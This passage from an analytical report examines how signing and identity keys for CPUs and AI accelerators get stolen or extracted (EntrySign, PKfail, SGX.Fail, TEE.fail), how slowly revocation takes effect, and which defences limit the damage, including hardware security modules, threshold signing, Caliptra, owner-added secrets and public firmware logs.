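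In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, made a comparable claim about Intel. He said his team had extracted the root provisioning key for SGX, the fused secret of which Intel keeps a copy, from a low-power Intel processor. Intel replied that the team had physical access to the machine and had used flaws that Intel had corrected years before. The claim matters less now that TEE.fail has produced forged reports from a current, fully updated server.

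### Microcode that AMD had not signed

The closest experiment to the theft of a firmware-signing key is EntrySign, which Google disclosed in February 2025. It involves microcode, the low-level code that determines how a CPU carries out its instructions. CPU makers fix faults by distributing microcode patches, and a CPU should accept only patches its maker has signed.

Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) credits five Google researchers with discovering that AMD's CPUs did not use a proper hash function to check patches. AMD had used CMAC instead, according to a message on Openwall's security mailing list (2025). Like a hash function, CMAC turns data into a short code, but it is secure only while its key is secret. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD had used an example key that the US standards institute NIST had published. Anyone who knows the key can construct different data with the same code, so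 the researchers could make the CPU accept a patch that AMD had never seen.

The researchers could do what a thief with AMD's private key could do, even though they didn't have the key. In the talk *EntrySign*, Google engineer spq (2025) said the researchers could run any microcode and change how the CPU's instructions behaved. Google also released tools that let others write their own patches.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, and a patch disappears when the machine restarts. For most owners this limits the danger, because an intruder with administrator rights can already do almost anything. Confidential computing, however, is designed to protect against the administrator. According to Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161*, malicious microcode could expose or alter the data of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. This could happen even if the virtual machine's own software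 were genuine, because the fault would lie in the processor.

Google's original advisory listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, and later accounts add Zen 5. The design mistake therefore affected every Zen generation on sale at the time, or about eight years of products. A stolen signing key would affect as many products only if AMD had used the same key for all of them.

AMD had corrected firmware for its servers ready in December 2024, nearly two months before Google published the advisory. Ubuntu notes that a complete fix requires a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. AMD also raised the version numbers that appear in attestation reports, according to Shen and Qin. A customer can therefore refuse to send data to a server without the fix, even if its operator claims to have installed it.

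That remedy worked because AMD's private key was still secret. Once AMD corrected the check, CPUs rejected forged patches and still accepted genuine ones. If someone had stolen the key, the corrected check would also have accepted the thief's validly signed patches. AMD would then have had to make every affected CPU trust a new key and reject the old one. EntrySign is therefore a good guide to what an attacker could do with a stolen signing key, but recovering from a key theft would be harder.

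### The security blocks of AI accelerators

No one appears to have published a similar extraction from an AI accelerator in 2026. The closest work on NVIDIA's Falcon security processor is still the research on the Nintendo Switch, which uses an older and much simpler chip. TEE.fail bypassed NVIDIA's attestation without attacking the GPU's security block.

The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) describes GPUBreach, an attack that exploits weaknesses in an NVIDIA GPU's memory and driver and can lead to control of the whole computer. The attack could do serious damage, but it would not give the attacker a key with which to forge the GPU's identity. The researchers reported it to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA said it might update its security guidance.

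The memory attacks on CPUs would be hard to repeat on an H100. A server's memory modules plug into slots where an interposer can fit, while the H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package without destroying the chip. The other methods are more worrying because accelerators also have boot ROMs, fuses and supply voltages, and a mistake in any of them could expose an identity key.

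The lack of a published attack is not strong evidence that the designs are sound. AI accelerators are expensive, their firmware is mostly closed, and researchers have studied them for less time than CPUs. The boot ROM flaw in Milan had been publicly known in outline since 2021, but no one publicly exploited it until Shen and Qin did in 2026. If accelerators follow the same pattern, a generation of them could be near the end of its working life before outsiders learn that its keys could be extracted.

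A cheap extraction method would also give an owner who wants to deceive a location check less reason to steal keys from the maker. Suppose extracting a GPU's identity key took 15 minutes, the time the Ritual essay gives for TEE.fail. Extracting the keys of 10,000 GPUs would take 2,500 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that would cost $125,000, or $12.50 per chip. Even if stealing the maker's complete key database cost only $10 million, theft would be cheaper only for a fleet of more than 800,000 chips. A thief who wanted to forge the identities of other people's GPUs would still have reason to attack the maker.

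## How long compromised keys stay trusted

Chips and verifiers keep accepting a compromised key until someone updates them to reject it, which has taken months or years with PCs. In the PKfail case, PC makers were still releasing firmware that relied on a leaked test key 17 months after the key appeared online. In the SGX.Fail case, Intel's attestation service kept approving machines with a known flaw for more than three months after the flaw was published.

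### Where each remedy acts

Revoking a certificate changes only the answer that NVIDIA's status server gives to verifiers, not the chip itself. The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that reuses such an answer could accept a revoked certificate for up to a day. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a way to store answers for a period that the customer's software sets, which could extend the time that a revoked certificate is accepted.

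The key that signs these answers would be harder to withdraw. Its certificate in NVIDIA's sample ran for three years, until October 2026, and included a flag that exempted it from revocation checks. Even after NVIDIA switched to a new key, verifiers could keep accepting false answers signed with the old one until its certificate expired or NVIDIA revoked the authority above it.

The chip keeps a version counter in its fuses and refuses any firmware release whose security version number is lower than the counter. An update can raise the counter by burning more fuses, and nobody can lower it again. This stops an owner from going back to firmware with a known flaw, but it doesn't stop a thief with the firmware-signing key, who can sign firmware with a higher number.

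A chip needs a spare key if it is to stop trusting the signing key itself. For example, its fuses could hold the hashes of four public keys, each with another fuse that cancels it. If a thief steals the first private key, the maker signs an update with the second, and the update burns the fuse that cancels the first. Four keys would let the maker recover from three thefts if it stored the private keys separately. The design also has to prevent firmware signed with the stolen key from cancelling the spares. It is unclear whether NVIDIA's GPUs have spare keys.

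An update can also replace an attestation key that leaked through a firmware flaw, as long as the fused secret is safe. The H100 makes and certifies the new key itself, so NVIDIA does not have to issue anything. The leaked key still works until verifiers reject reports from the old firmware.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Effect on a chip that stays offline | Owner's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate revocation | Verifier | Verifiers reject the chip's reports | Not needed |
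| Version counter | Chip | Blocks only the versions it already blocked | Needed to install the update |
| Spare key slot | Chip | None | Needed to install the update |
| New attestation key | Chip, then verifier | None, though verifiers can reject the old firmware | Needed to install the update |

Of the four remedies, only revocation works against an owner who won't cooperate, and only if the owner needs someone else to accept the chip's attestation reports. The owner of a smuggled GPU who never attests it can ignore all four.

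Even a local verifier must check with NVIDIA whether certificates have been revoked, so a customer on a closed network must either do without attestation or rely on stored results that may be out of date.

### PKfail and the test keys in finished PCs

On a PC, UEFI Secure Boot decides which programs may run before the operating system starts. A master key called the Platform Key controls its lists of trusted and forbidden software. Anyone with the private half of this key can change those lists and make the PC run malicious code at startup.

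Each PC maker should create its own Platform Key. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to many of them, probably included a test key in its sample code and expected them to replace it. Several makers shipped the test key, although its certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST".

In January 2023, someone published source code from AMI and the hardware maker AAeon on GitHub, along with the private half of one test key. The key was in a file encrypted with a four-character password. The files stayed online until June, when GitHub received a copyright complaint. Matrosov and Pagani found the key in firmware for 364 products from seven companies, including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. The earliest firmware dated from April 2018 and the latest from June 2024, a year after the files came down, even though the key's certificate had expired in November 2021.

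Binarly noticed the problem in 2024 and searched about 80,000 firmware images. Its *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports that more than 10 per cent of the images used a test key. Among those released in the previous four years, the figure was 8 per cent. The report lists almost 900 affected devices and 22 different test keys, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024. Binarly reported finding the private half of only one of these keys, so the 10 per cent figure includes many images whose keys may still be secret.

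Binarly also opened a free service for checking firmware. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, September 2024) reports test keys in 791 of the 10,095 images uploaded to it, or 7.8 per cent. (The paper gives 8.5 per cent, which is the ratio of affected images to safe ones.) By October 2025 the count had risen to 1,380 of 13,125, or 10.5 per cent. About 19 per cent of the roughly 3,000 images uploaded between the two counts had test keys.

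The counts show that affected firmware was still around more than a year after the disclosure. They do not establish that the problem was growing, because people choose what to upload, and those who suspect a problem may be more likely to use the service. The counts also cover firmware images rather than machines.

New products improved much faster. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware released in 2025. Within about six months, public disclosure seems to have stopped manufacturers from shipping the test keys, but it could not replace the keys in PCs people already owned.

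A firmware update can replace a Platform Key, but not the fused hashes that keep leaked Boot Guard keys in use. The long delay therefore had more to do with how companies managed their products than with hardware limits. One key in the uploads was an Insyde test key created in 2011, whose certificate expired in 2012. Pagani inferred from certificates created in 2024 in the same firmware that some devices still on the market that year used the key.

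Revocation can also fail because a list is out of date. In July 2024 Microsoft added several flawed programs to its list of software that Secure Boot should block. According to Matrosov and Pagani, the UEFI Forum, an industry body, left them off its own list, which other suppliers used, for about six months. PCs that relied on the Forum's list therefore remained vulnerable to a published Secure Boot bypass.

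### SGX.Fail and the machines that Intel still approved

SGX.Fail shows how long a chipmaker may take to stop vouching for hardware it knows is unsafe, though it concerns a flaw in Intel's processors rather than a stolen key. The flaw, ÆPIC Leak, let someone who controlled a computer extract secrets from SGX, and the attack code was public. Researchers told Intel about the flaw privately in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022.

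Two months after the vulnerability was published, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues found in *SoK* that Intel's attestation service still gave vulnerable machines its highest rating, TRUSTED. Intel had planned to withdraw that rating by 7 March 2023, nearly seven months after publication. After the researchers contacted Intel, it moved the date to 29 November 2022 for some machines, 112 days after publication, and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktop PCs.

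Intel delayed withdrawing the rating so that manufacturers would have time to update their machines. An SGX processor of this type derives its attestation keys before the operating system starts, so an operating system update comes too late to restore the rating. The owner needs new firmware from the computer or motherboard maker. If Intel had withdrawn the rating immediately, it would also have rejected honest owners who had no update to install.

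Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long those updates took for six earlier SGX flaws. Their data covered about 5,300 first fixes from six manufacturers, each for one flaw on one product. The median manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release half of its fixes. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures exclude products that never received a fix and measure when manufacturers released updates, not when owners installed them. Microsoft released Windows updates for three of the six flaws within a week, but those updates could not restore the attestation rating.

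To show what an attacker could do during the delay, the researchers bought a vulnerable server, used it to join Secret Network (the blockchain that TEE.fail later attacked), and extracted the network's master key. The network's rules barred vulnerable machines, but it relied on Intel's rating to identify them. Three days after the researchers reported the problem, Secret Network stopped all new machines from joining, including safe ones. A month later, it began readmitting processors without the flaw.

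A verifier can also accept a machine that the chipmaker has rated out of date. PowerDVD, a program that plays encrypted films on PCs, accepted machines with this rating from Intel because its maker, CyberLink, could not expect ordinary users to update their firmware. Researchers used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract attestation keys from one such PC, and then obtained the keys for decrypting films.

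### The cost of revoking a shared certificate

Suppose one NVIDIA provisioning authority has certified 500,000 GPUs, and a thief steals its key and uses it to certify 20 fake GPUs. If NVIDIA revokes the authority's certificate, verifiers will reject all 500,000 genuine GPUs along with the 20 fakes.

The genuine GPUs would still run, but customers who require attestation would not send them data. If a tenth of them did confidential work and rented for $2 an hour, their operators could lose

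50,000 × $2 × 24 = $2.4 million a day

The median delay in the SGX survey was 52 days. If NVIDIA took that long to restore trust, the loss would be about $125 million. The actual loss would probably be lower, because operators could rent some of the idle GPUs to customers who do not need attestation.

Matrosov and Pagani describe the same trade-off for PC makers. A few keys are easier to track and protect than many, but if one leaks, the company has to update every device instead of only some of them.

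NVIDIA would have several alternatives to immediate revocation:

| Choice | What NVIDIA needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke after a delay | A replacement ready by the deadline | The thief can go on forging GPUs until then |
| Keep the certificate but accept only listed GPUs | Complete production records and updated verifiers | Older verifiers still accept forgeries |
| Issue new certificates, then revoke the old authority | A new authority, records of the GPUs' public keys and a way to deliver the certificates | The thief can go on forging GPUs while this takes place |
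| Replace the GPUs | 500,000 new chips | At $30,000 each, a cost of $15 billion |

The list of genuine GPUs, with a 32-byte hash of each certificate, would take up 16 megabytes, which a verifier could easily download. But NVIDIA would have to be sure that the thief had not added fake GPUs to the production records.

Re-certification is possible because the thief has the authority's key but not the keys inside the GPUs. A new authority could sign an identity certificate for each GPU's existing public key without changing the GPU's fuses. NVIDIA could distribute the new authority's certificate in a driver update. Distributing the identity certificates would be harder because, as Gu and colleagues found, the verifier gets each one from the GPU. NVIDIA would have to write a new certificate to every card or change verifiers to download it from a server. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has prepared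 for either.

The new authority would also need to know which public keys belong to real GPUs. If the factory recorded them, NVIDIA could issue all the new certificates without physical access to the GPUs. If it did not, the old certificates could not show which keys are real, because forgeries have them too, and someone might have to inspect every chip. At 15 minutes each, inspecting 500,000 chips would take 125,000 hours, or about a year for 60 people, not counting travel.

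Issuing new certificates would not help if the thief had copied the GPUs' identity keys, because the thief would also have the keys that the new certificates certify. NVIDIA would have to replace the chips unless they contained a spare secret.

Intel may already have a similar problem with an older processor. Mark Ermolov, who announced in 2024 that another SGX key had been extracted, said in March 2026 that he had extracted the key that protects fused secrets in Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. The security blog Unmitigated Risk says this compromises the keys for that whole generation and that no update can fix it. If so, the only remedy is for verifiers to stop trusting Gemini Lake chips. The blog adds that nobody has demonstrated the attack on current server processors.

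### Thefts that nobody has noticed

No one revokes a key before discovering that it is compromised. The total time for which a stolen key remains useful is

time to discovery + time for the maker to act + time for verifiers and owners to follow

Storm-0558 may have held Microsoft's signing key for about two years before anyone noticed. If the theft of an accelerator maker's key went unnoticed for two years, and the maker and its customers then took 112 days to withdraw the key, the thief could use it for 842 days. Halving the time to discovery would shorten that period by 43 per cent, compared with only 7 per cent for halving the withdrawal time.

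Late discovery also makes it harder to decide what to revoke. NVIDIA might want to reject only certificates issued after the theft, but it might not know when the theft happened. The thief could also put an earlier date on a forged certificate. To tell older certificates from backdated ones, NVIDIA would need a separate record of when it issued each certificate.

Revocation cannot recover data that a customer has already released. In Secret Network's case, an attacker only had to join with a vulnerable machine before the network closed registration. The machine would hold a protected copy of the master key, which the attacker could extract months later without contacting the network again. The developers estimated that 4 per cent of the machines registered before the closure were potentially vulnerable. That estimate excludes attackers who hid their registration, and SGX.Fail's *How Stuff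 Gets eXposed* warns that nobody can know for certain whether anyone had already used the attack.

An expiry date could end trust in a stolen key even if nobody discovers the theft. But the GPU certificate chain in Intel's sample doesn't expire until the year 9999, and the test keys in PKfail and NVIDIA's old driver certificates could still be used after they expired.

### From PCs to data centres

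A large data centre would probably install an update faster than the PC cases suggest. Most PC owners rarely update their firmware. A cloud company has staff for this work and thousands of similar machines, so it can test an update once and install it on all of them. NVIDIA also distributes some GPU firmware with its driver, so those updates don't have to wait for a motherboard maker. Intel has since removed a similar delay by letting operating systems update the security version on newer SGX machines.

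The delays before installation are more relevant to data centres. A data centre cannot install an update before the maker finishes it, and in the SGX case Intel released updates for popular servers later than for some other machines. Server makers can also leave a bad key in place. Matrosov and Pagani found a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST" in the management controllers of some Supermicro servers. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and was as well protected as its production keys. Months later, Supermicro's latest firmware for those servers still used the test key.

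Central management doesn't help if the operator is the attacker. A dishonest cloud company could update its machines within hours but would have no reason to install an update that revoked a stolen key it was using. Its customers would have to rely on revocation at the verifier, a check that many organisations find difficult to run. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC in which 84 per cent of respondents named validating attestation as their main challenge in adopting confidential computing.

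No public study appears to have measured how quickly AI data centres update their GPUs or stop accepting revoked certificates. The 52-day median is therefore only a rough guide to how long an accelerator maker's partners might take to release a fix.

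## Ways to limit the damage of a stolen key

A maker may need months to withdraw a stolen key, so the damage depends much on the precautions it took before the theft. It can store its keys where intruders cannot copy them, and it can design its chips so that one stolen key is not enough to deceive a customer. The most detailed public example of such a design is Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips. Its specification, *Caliptra*, is published by the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the project.

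### Keeping keys in hardware security modules

The signing server sends the hash of a firmware release to a hardware security module (HSM), which returns a signature without the key leaving the device. An intruder who takes over the server can request signatures but cannot copy the key. The maker can end the abuse by removing the intruder, although chips will still accept whatever the HSM has already signed.

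HSMs protect firmware signing better than they protect chip certification at the factory. A maker releases firmware seldom enough for people to review each signing request, but the provisioning authority has to certify every chip on a production line. In Caliptra's design, that authority is an HSM connected to the line. An intruder who can get the HSM to certify false chips does not need the key. The maker can check for this by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips produced, but the count has to be exact, because 20 false certificates among 500,000 would be only 0.004 per cent of the total. The verification service has a similar weakness because it signs around the clock.

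Separate keys for each product and generation, like a regulator's batch keys, limit the damage only if one break-in cannot expose them all. For one type of firmware key, CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys in several hardware security modules (HSMs) in different places.

Caliptra can also require two signatures from the maker, each using a different algorithm, in case a quantum computer breaks one of the algorithms. The second signature would add almost no protection against theft if the two private keys were stored together, but if different staff kept them at different sites, a thief would have to steal from both places.

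### Signing with any three of five holders

Threshold signing divides a private key among several holders so that no one person or computer has all of it. Suppose a maker wants any three of five employees to be able to sign. To divide the secret number 7, it chooses a curve whose value at zero is 7:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

The holders receive the values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this type. The first three holders, for example, could recover the secret by calculating

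3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Two holders could not recover the secret, because many curves with different values at zero pass through their two points. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

The holders never do this sum, since it would put the whole key on one computer. Each holder uses their share to calculate part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature. Existing chips can check it against a single public key, so the maker does not have to change them. The main drawbacks are the extra time and organisation needed. With ECDSA, the holders have to exchange extra messages for each signature, because its formula involves a second secret number that none of them is allowed to know.

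If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of compromising any one holder, the chance of compromising at least three of the five would be about 0.9 per cent. This assumes that the five are independent, which would not be true of five employees with the same model of laptop and the same administrator.

Threshold signing fails if the holders approve a malicious file. An intruder can alter the firmware on the build server, the computer that turns source code into a finished program, and wait for the company to sign it. The holders see only a hash, and they cannot tell from looking at it whether the firmware is genuine. In 2020 intruders used this approach against the software company SolarWinds, which then sent its customers malicious updates with valid signatures.

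A better procedure is for each holder to build the firmware separately from the source code and refuse to sign if the hashes differ. Caliptra's signed firmware files help by including an identifier for the exact version of the source code. Separate builds would expose a corrupted build server, but someone would have to read the source code to find a backdoor in it.

### Secrets that the maker never has

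Unlike Gemalto, a GPU maker does not need to keep copies of the keys in its products, and Caliptra lets it avoid having any. While the chip is in the factory, a random number generator inside it produces a secret seed for the fuses. The chip derives its identity key from this seed and releases only the public key, which the provisioning authority certifies, so a thief who copied every file in the factory would not get any private identity keys.

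The specification also lets the maker generate the seed outside the chip and inject it, or combine an outside value with the chip's own. Thales offers HSMs to Caliptra users for injecting identity secrets and protecting certificate keys. A customer who knows only that a chip contains Caliptra therefore can't tell whether its secret exists elsewhere. Combining the two values is safest, because a thief with the factory's records would lack the chip's value, and a fault in the chip's generator would not by itself make the seed predictable.

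Caliptra scrambles the seed in the fuses with a key that is part of the circuit design. CHIPS Alliance advises chipmakers to assume that any secret in the design has low value and will have none within "a number of quarters". Someone who stole the design files could unscramble the seeds but would still have to read the fuses of each chip. An intruder in the factory could also submit their own public key in place of a chip's. Caliptra 1.0 did not fully prevent this, and version 2.0 added protection for the chip's certificate request.

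Caliptra also makes a stolen debug credential less useful. When someone unlocks a Caliptra block for debugging, the hardware erases the block's secrets before opening the debug port, and the seed reverts to a well-known test value, so the operator in the hospital example could not use the port to copy the chip's identity key.

OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for another open-source root of trust, describes a design with no certifying key to steal. Each chip signs its own identity certificate, and verifiers look it up in the maker's registry of genuine chips. The maker can also revoke chips one at a time. But verifiers need access to the registry, and an intruder who could add entries to it could still pass off fake chips as genuine.

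### A secret added by the owner

A thief might copy a chip's seed before the chip leaves the factory. Caliptra therefore lets the owner have the chip burn another random value into its fuses. After the next reset, the chip derives a second identity key from the seed and the new value, which someone with only the seed can't calculate. The owner records the new public key and accepts no other for that chip. This also protects the owner if someone steals the provisioning authority's key, because a fake chip's key would not be among those the owner recorded.

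The method is weakest at the first registration, when a thief with the seed could substitute their own key. CHIPS Alliance tells owners not to rely on the factory identity alone at that stage and expects them to add the value in a "clean room environment". A chip has room for only two such values, so a second-hand buyer may find both slots taken. The method also fails if a thief reads the fuses later, such as when the chip is returned to the maker for repair.

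A list kept by the GPU's owner would not help the hospital, because the owner is the attacker in that example. A regulator also faces a hostile owner, but an inspector could fill both slots before export and record the resulting key. Location checks could then rely on that key, and a thief with only the maker's secrets could not answer them.

### A second signature on firmware

Caliptra's own firmware carries a signature from the maker and another from the chip's owner. The boot ROM checks the maker's key against a hash in the fuses. Caliptra accepts up to four elliptic-curve keys from the maker and has a fuse to cancel each one, so it has the spare keys that NVIDIA's GPUs may lack. The owner can also burn a hash of its own key into the fuses. The chip then refuses firmware without the owner's signature, so a thief with only the maker's key cannot run malicious code on it.

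The owner has to run a signing service and approve every update. Resale is also more complicated. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, either the chip's creator or the previous owner has to endorse the new owner's key.

A dishonest operator would sign malicious firmware, so the second signature does not protect the operator's customers. But Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestation certificate, so the hospital could insist on chips whose firmware needs a signature from a company it trusts more than the operator.

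How much firmware the second signature covers depends on how the maker uses Caliptra. In the older passive mode, the rest of the chip loads its own firmware and Caliptra only records the hashes. A thief with the maker's key for that other firmware could avoid the owner's check, though attestation might expose the thief's firmware. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware before it runs.

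Caliptra also keeps a cumulative record of which versions of its own firmware have run since the last full restart. An operator who ran a malicious version and then updated to a genuine one could not erase the malicious version's entry without fully restarting the chip.

### Public logs of signed firmware

A public log would make it harder to use a stolen signing key in secret. The maker adds the hash of every firmware release to a list that anyone can read, and verifiers reject firmware that is not on it. A thief would have to add malicious firmware to the list for it to pass attestation, which would give the maker's staff a chance to notice a release they never made. Browsers already use similar logs for website certificates.

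The entries of such a log form a tree of hashes, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The main drawback is that someone has to watch the log for unexpected entries. The log also has no effect on a chip that nobody attests.

NVIDIA's published reference measurements offer some protection, but a thief with the key that signs them could send a false record to one customer without anyone else seeing it. A public log of the measurements would let every customer confirm that they see the same list. A log of device certificates could similarly expose certificates for GPUs that don't exist.

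A log still does not show that the firmware is safe. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs its measurements. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google does not publish the source code, and outsiders cannot reproduce the build. They can recognise Google's firmware but can't easily tell whether it has a backdoor.

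### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

As of late 2026, no maker appears to have publicly named an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft aimed to use it in their chips in 2024, with AMD to follow. CHIPS Alliance calls it a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips, which describes a plan but doesn't identify a product.

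When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 accelerators in July, it advertised secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and hardware-based protections, but did not mention Caliptra. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a control chip for servers, rather than an accelerator. Some accelerators may contain Caliptra without their makers having announced it.

The newest protections are especially unlikely to be in use, because a new hardware block usually takes years to reach a finished chip. CHIPS Alliance's presentation *Caliptra* (2025) dates version 2.0 of the project to April 2025 and lists support for programming the seed among that version's new features.

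Size is unlikely to be the obstacle. CHIPS Alliance puts the block's area at about a quarter of a square millimetre, roughly 0.03 per cent of an H100, and says the block starts and creates its certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. Later versions may be larger. The accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography is nearly twice the size of the elliptic-curve engine, according to figures from Microsoft (2025).

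### Open designs and their critics

Publishing a design leaves a thief nothing to gain by stealing it, and lets outsiders look for mistakes before they become permanent. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to assess version 0.9 of Caliptra in August and September 2023, about five months before version 1.0 (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). Among other things, NCC Group set out to test the defences against fault injection and whether a chip in debug mode could still produce certificates that led back to its maker. An outside reviewer of AMD's microcode check would probably have recognised that it used a published example key.

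Critics of open security hardware point out that attackers can read the design too, and that a maker can't correct a boot ROM once its chips are on sale. Because Caliptra is a shared design, an error in its ROM could also affect every company that used it, whereas the error in AMD's microcode check affected only AMD's processors.

The public files also cover only part of the chip. Each maker still designs the physical layout and the fuses, and a customer cannot easily confirm that a finished chip matches the files. The specification itself is incomplete, and Revision 2.1 notes that the security analysis of one optional boot step is still under way.

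Shared designs can spread mistakes, but secrecy offers little protection against states, the attackers who matter most here. A state that can steal a private design can study it for flaws that independent reviewers had no chance to find. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan for its guard processor. Both are open designs, so using either would make stealing the processor's design less valuable.

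### Evidence from more than one maker

A confidential GPU already relies on two makers, but relying on both can increase the risk, because a thief who can forge either maker's report may reach the data. If the thefts are independent, a thief with a 5 per cent chance of stealing each maker's key has a nearly 10 per cent chance of getting at least one. If both makers had to sign the same claim, the thief would need both keys, and the chance of getting them would be 0.25 per cent.

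The data centre's operator could supply a second signature. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs an identifier that appears in the CPU's attestation report. An attacker who took a key from a server at home could still forge Intel's part of the evidence but would lack the operator's signature. Resetting the processor's SGX identity changes the identifier and invalidates old endorsements. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and no one had announced an equivalent for AMD. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro system already include an operator's signature in their own formats. The measure helps a customer who trusts the operator and fears an impostor, but not the hospital in the example.

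Binding the GPU's report to its virtual machine would let a verifier detect the relayed report in the TEE.fail experiment. When the driver and GPU negotiate their traffic keys, the GPU could include a hash of the exchange in its signed report, and the CPU could include the same hash in its own. A report from a GPU in another computer would then contain the wrong hash. This might need only new firmware and verifiers, since the chips can already sign such values. It would not stop a thief who could forge the CPU's report and had a real GPU to negotiate with.

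### Known machines and physical inspection

Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, sends people to confirm that specific processors are under a given provider's control. Verifiers could then reject any machine not on the resulting list, even if its certificates were valid. The Ritual essay says that visiting individual processors will not scale and that the project's public registry could not yet be searched. Two more advanced levels, one with continuous monitoring, existed only as plans.

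A list of known machines lets verifiers reject identities made up for chips that don't exist, but not copies of a listed machine's identity, so verifiers would still have to watch for duplicates or check the machine's location.

Tamper-evident seals can preserve some of the value of an inspection after the inspector leaves. The inspector closes the server with a seal that has a unique pattern, photographs the seal, and checks it against the photograph at the next visit. Anyone who opened the server to attach an interposer or remove a GPU would have to reproduce the seal to avoid detection.

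Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If an owner had opened 500 of 10,000 sealed servers, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the owner had opened only 10, inspectors would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Repairs add to the work, because technicians will break seals for legitimate reasons and someone has to record each case.

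Seals give a regulator evidence of facts such as the number of chips in a building, and nobody can forge that evidence with a stolen key. They provide no evidence about chips the owner never declared, and they would not detect a forged licence, because the owner can load one without opening a server.

### Sharing a licence key between governments

Threshold signing is more attractive for licences than for firmware, because governments may not trust one another with the whole key. If any three of five key shares are enough to sign, licensing can also continue after two are lost, so the regulator needs fewer backups that thieves could target.

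The drawback is that governments can refuse to sign. If *n* governments hold shares and *k* of them must approve a licence, a thief needs *k* shares, but any *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block the licence. Raising *k* therefore makes theft harder but lets fewer governments block a licence. The last column below assumes that each government's system is independently out of service 5 per cent of the time.

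| Approvals needed | Shares a thief needs | Refusals that block a licence | Chance that outages prevent signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 | Almost zero |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 per cent |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 23 per cent |

Under a three-of-five rule, a government that already holds one share needs to steal only two more, or persuade two allies to cooperate.

Officials could not approve licences one by one. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 licence-checking circuits that need two licences a day, which comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Governments would have to agree on a list of permitted chips and let computers sign the licences. An intruder could then get licences for smuggled chips without the key by adding the chips to the list, which would be easier if all the governments copied it from one source.

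Longer licences would give governments more time to settle a dispute, but they would also let a chip run longer after a government wanted it stopped. A majority rule seems the better compromise for licences that working chips need every few days. Unanimity suits decisions that can wait, such as approving new firmware or the licence key for the next generation of chips. Companies could hold key shares too, but a chipmaker would have a commercial interest in approving its customers' licences.

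### Measures matched to secrets

| Stolen secret | What makes theft harder | What limits the damage | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver certificate | HSM | CPU attestation of the exact software | Customers who accept any signed driver |
| Firmware-signing key | HSM and threshold signing | Owner's signature, spare keys and a firmware log | Customers of a dishonest owner who do not attest |
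| Debug-unlock credential | HSM, with a different token for each chip | Erasing secrets before debugging starts | Chips that do not erase them |
| One device identity key | Shielded fuses | Owner's added secret; checks for duplicates | Customers whose operator is the thief |
| Factory database of identity keys | On-chip generation, which leaves no database | Owner's added secret | Chips with injected secrets |
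| Provisioning authority's key | HSM with an exact count of certificates | A registry or log of genuine chips | Verifiers that check only the certificate chain |
| Reference-measurement key | HSM and threshold signing | A firmware log | Customers who do not consult the log |
| Verification service's key | HSM | A local check of the original evidence | Customers who accept the verdict alone |
| Licence key | Shares held by several governments | Separate keys for each batch; inspection | Undeclared chips |
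| Design of the security block | Little, once partners and factories have copies | An open design with outside review | Flaws that reviewers miss |
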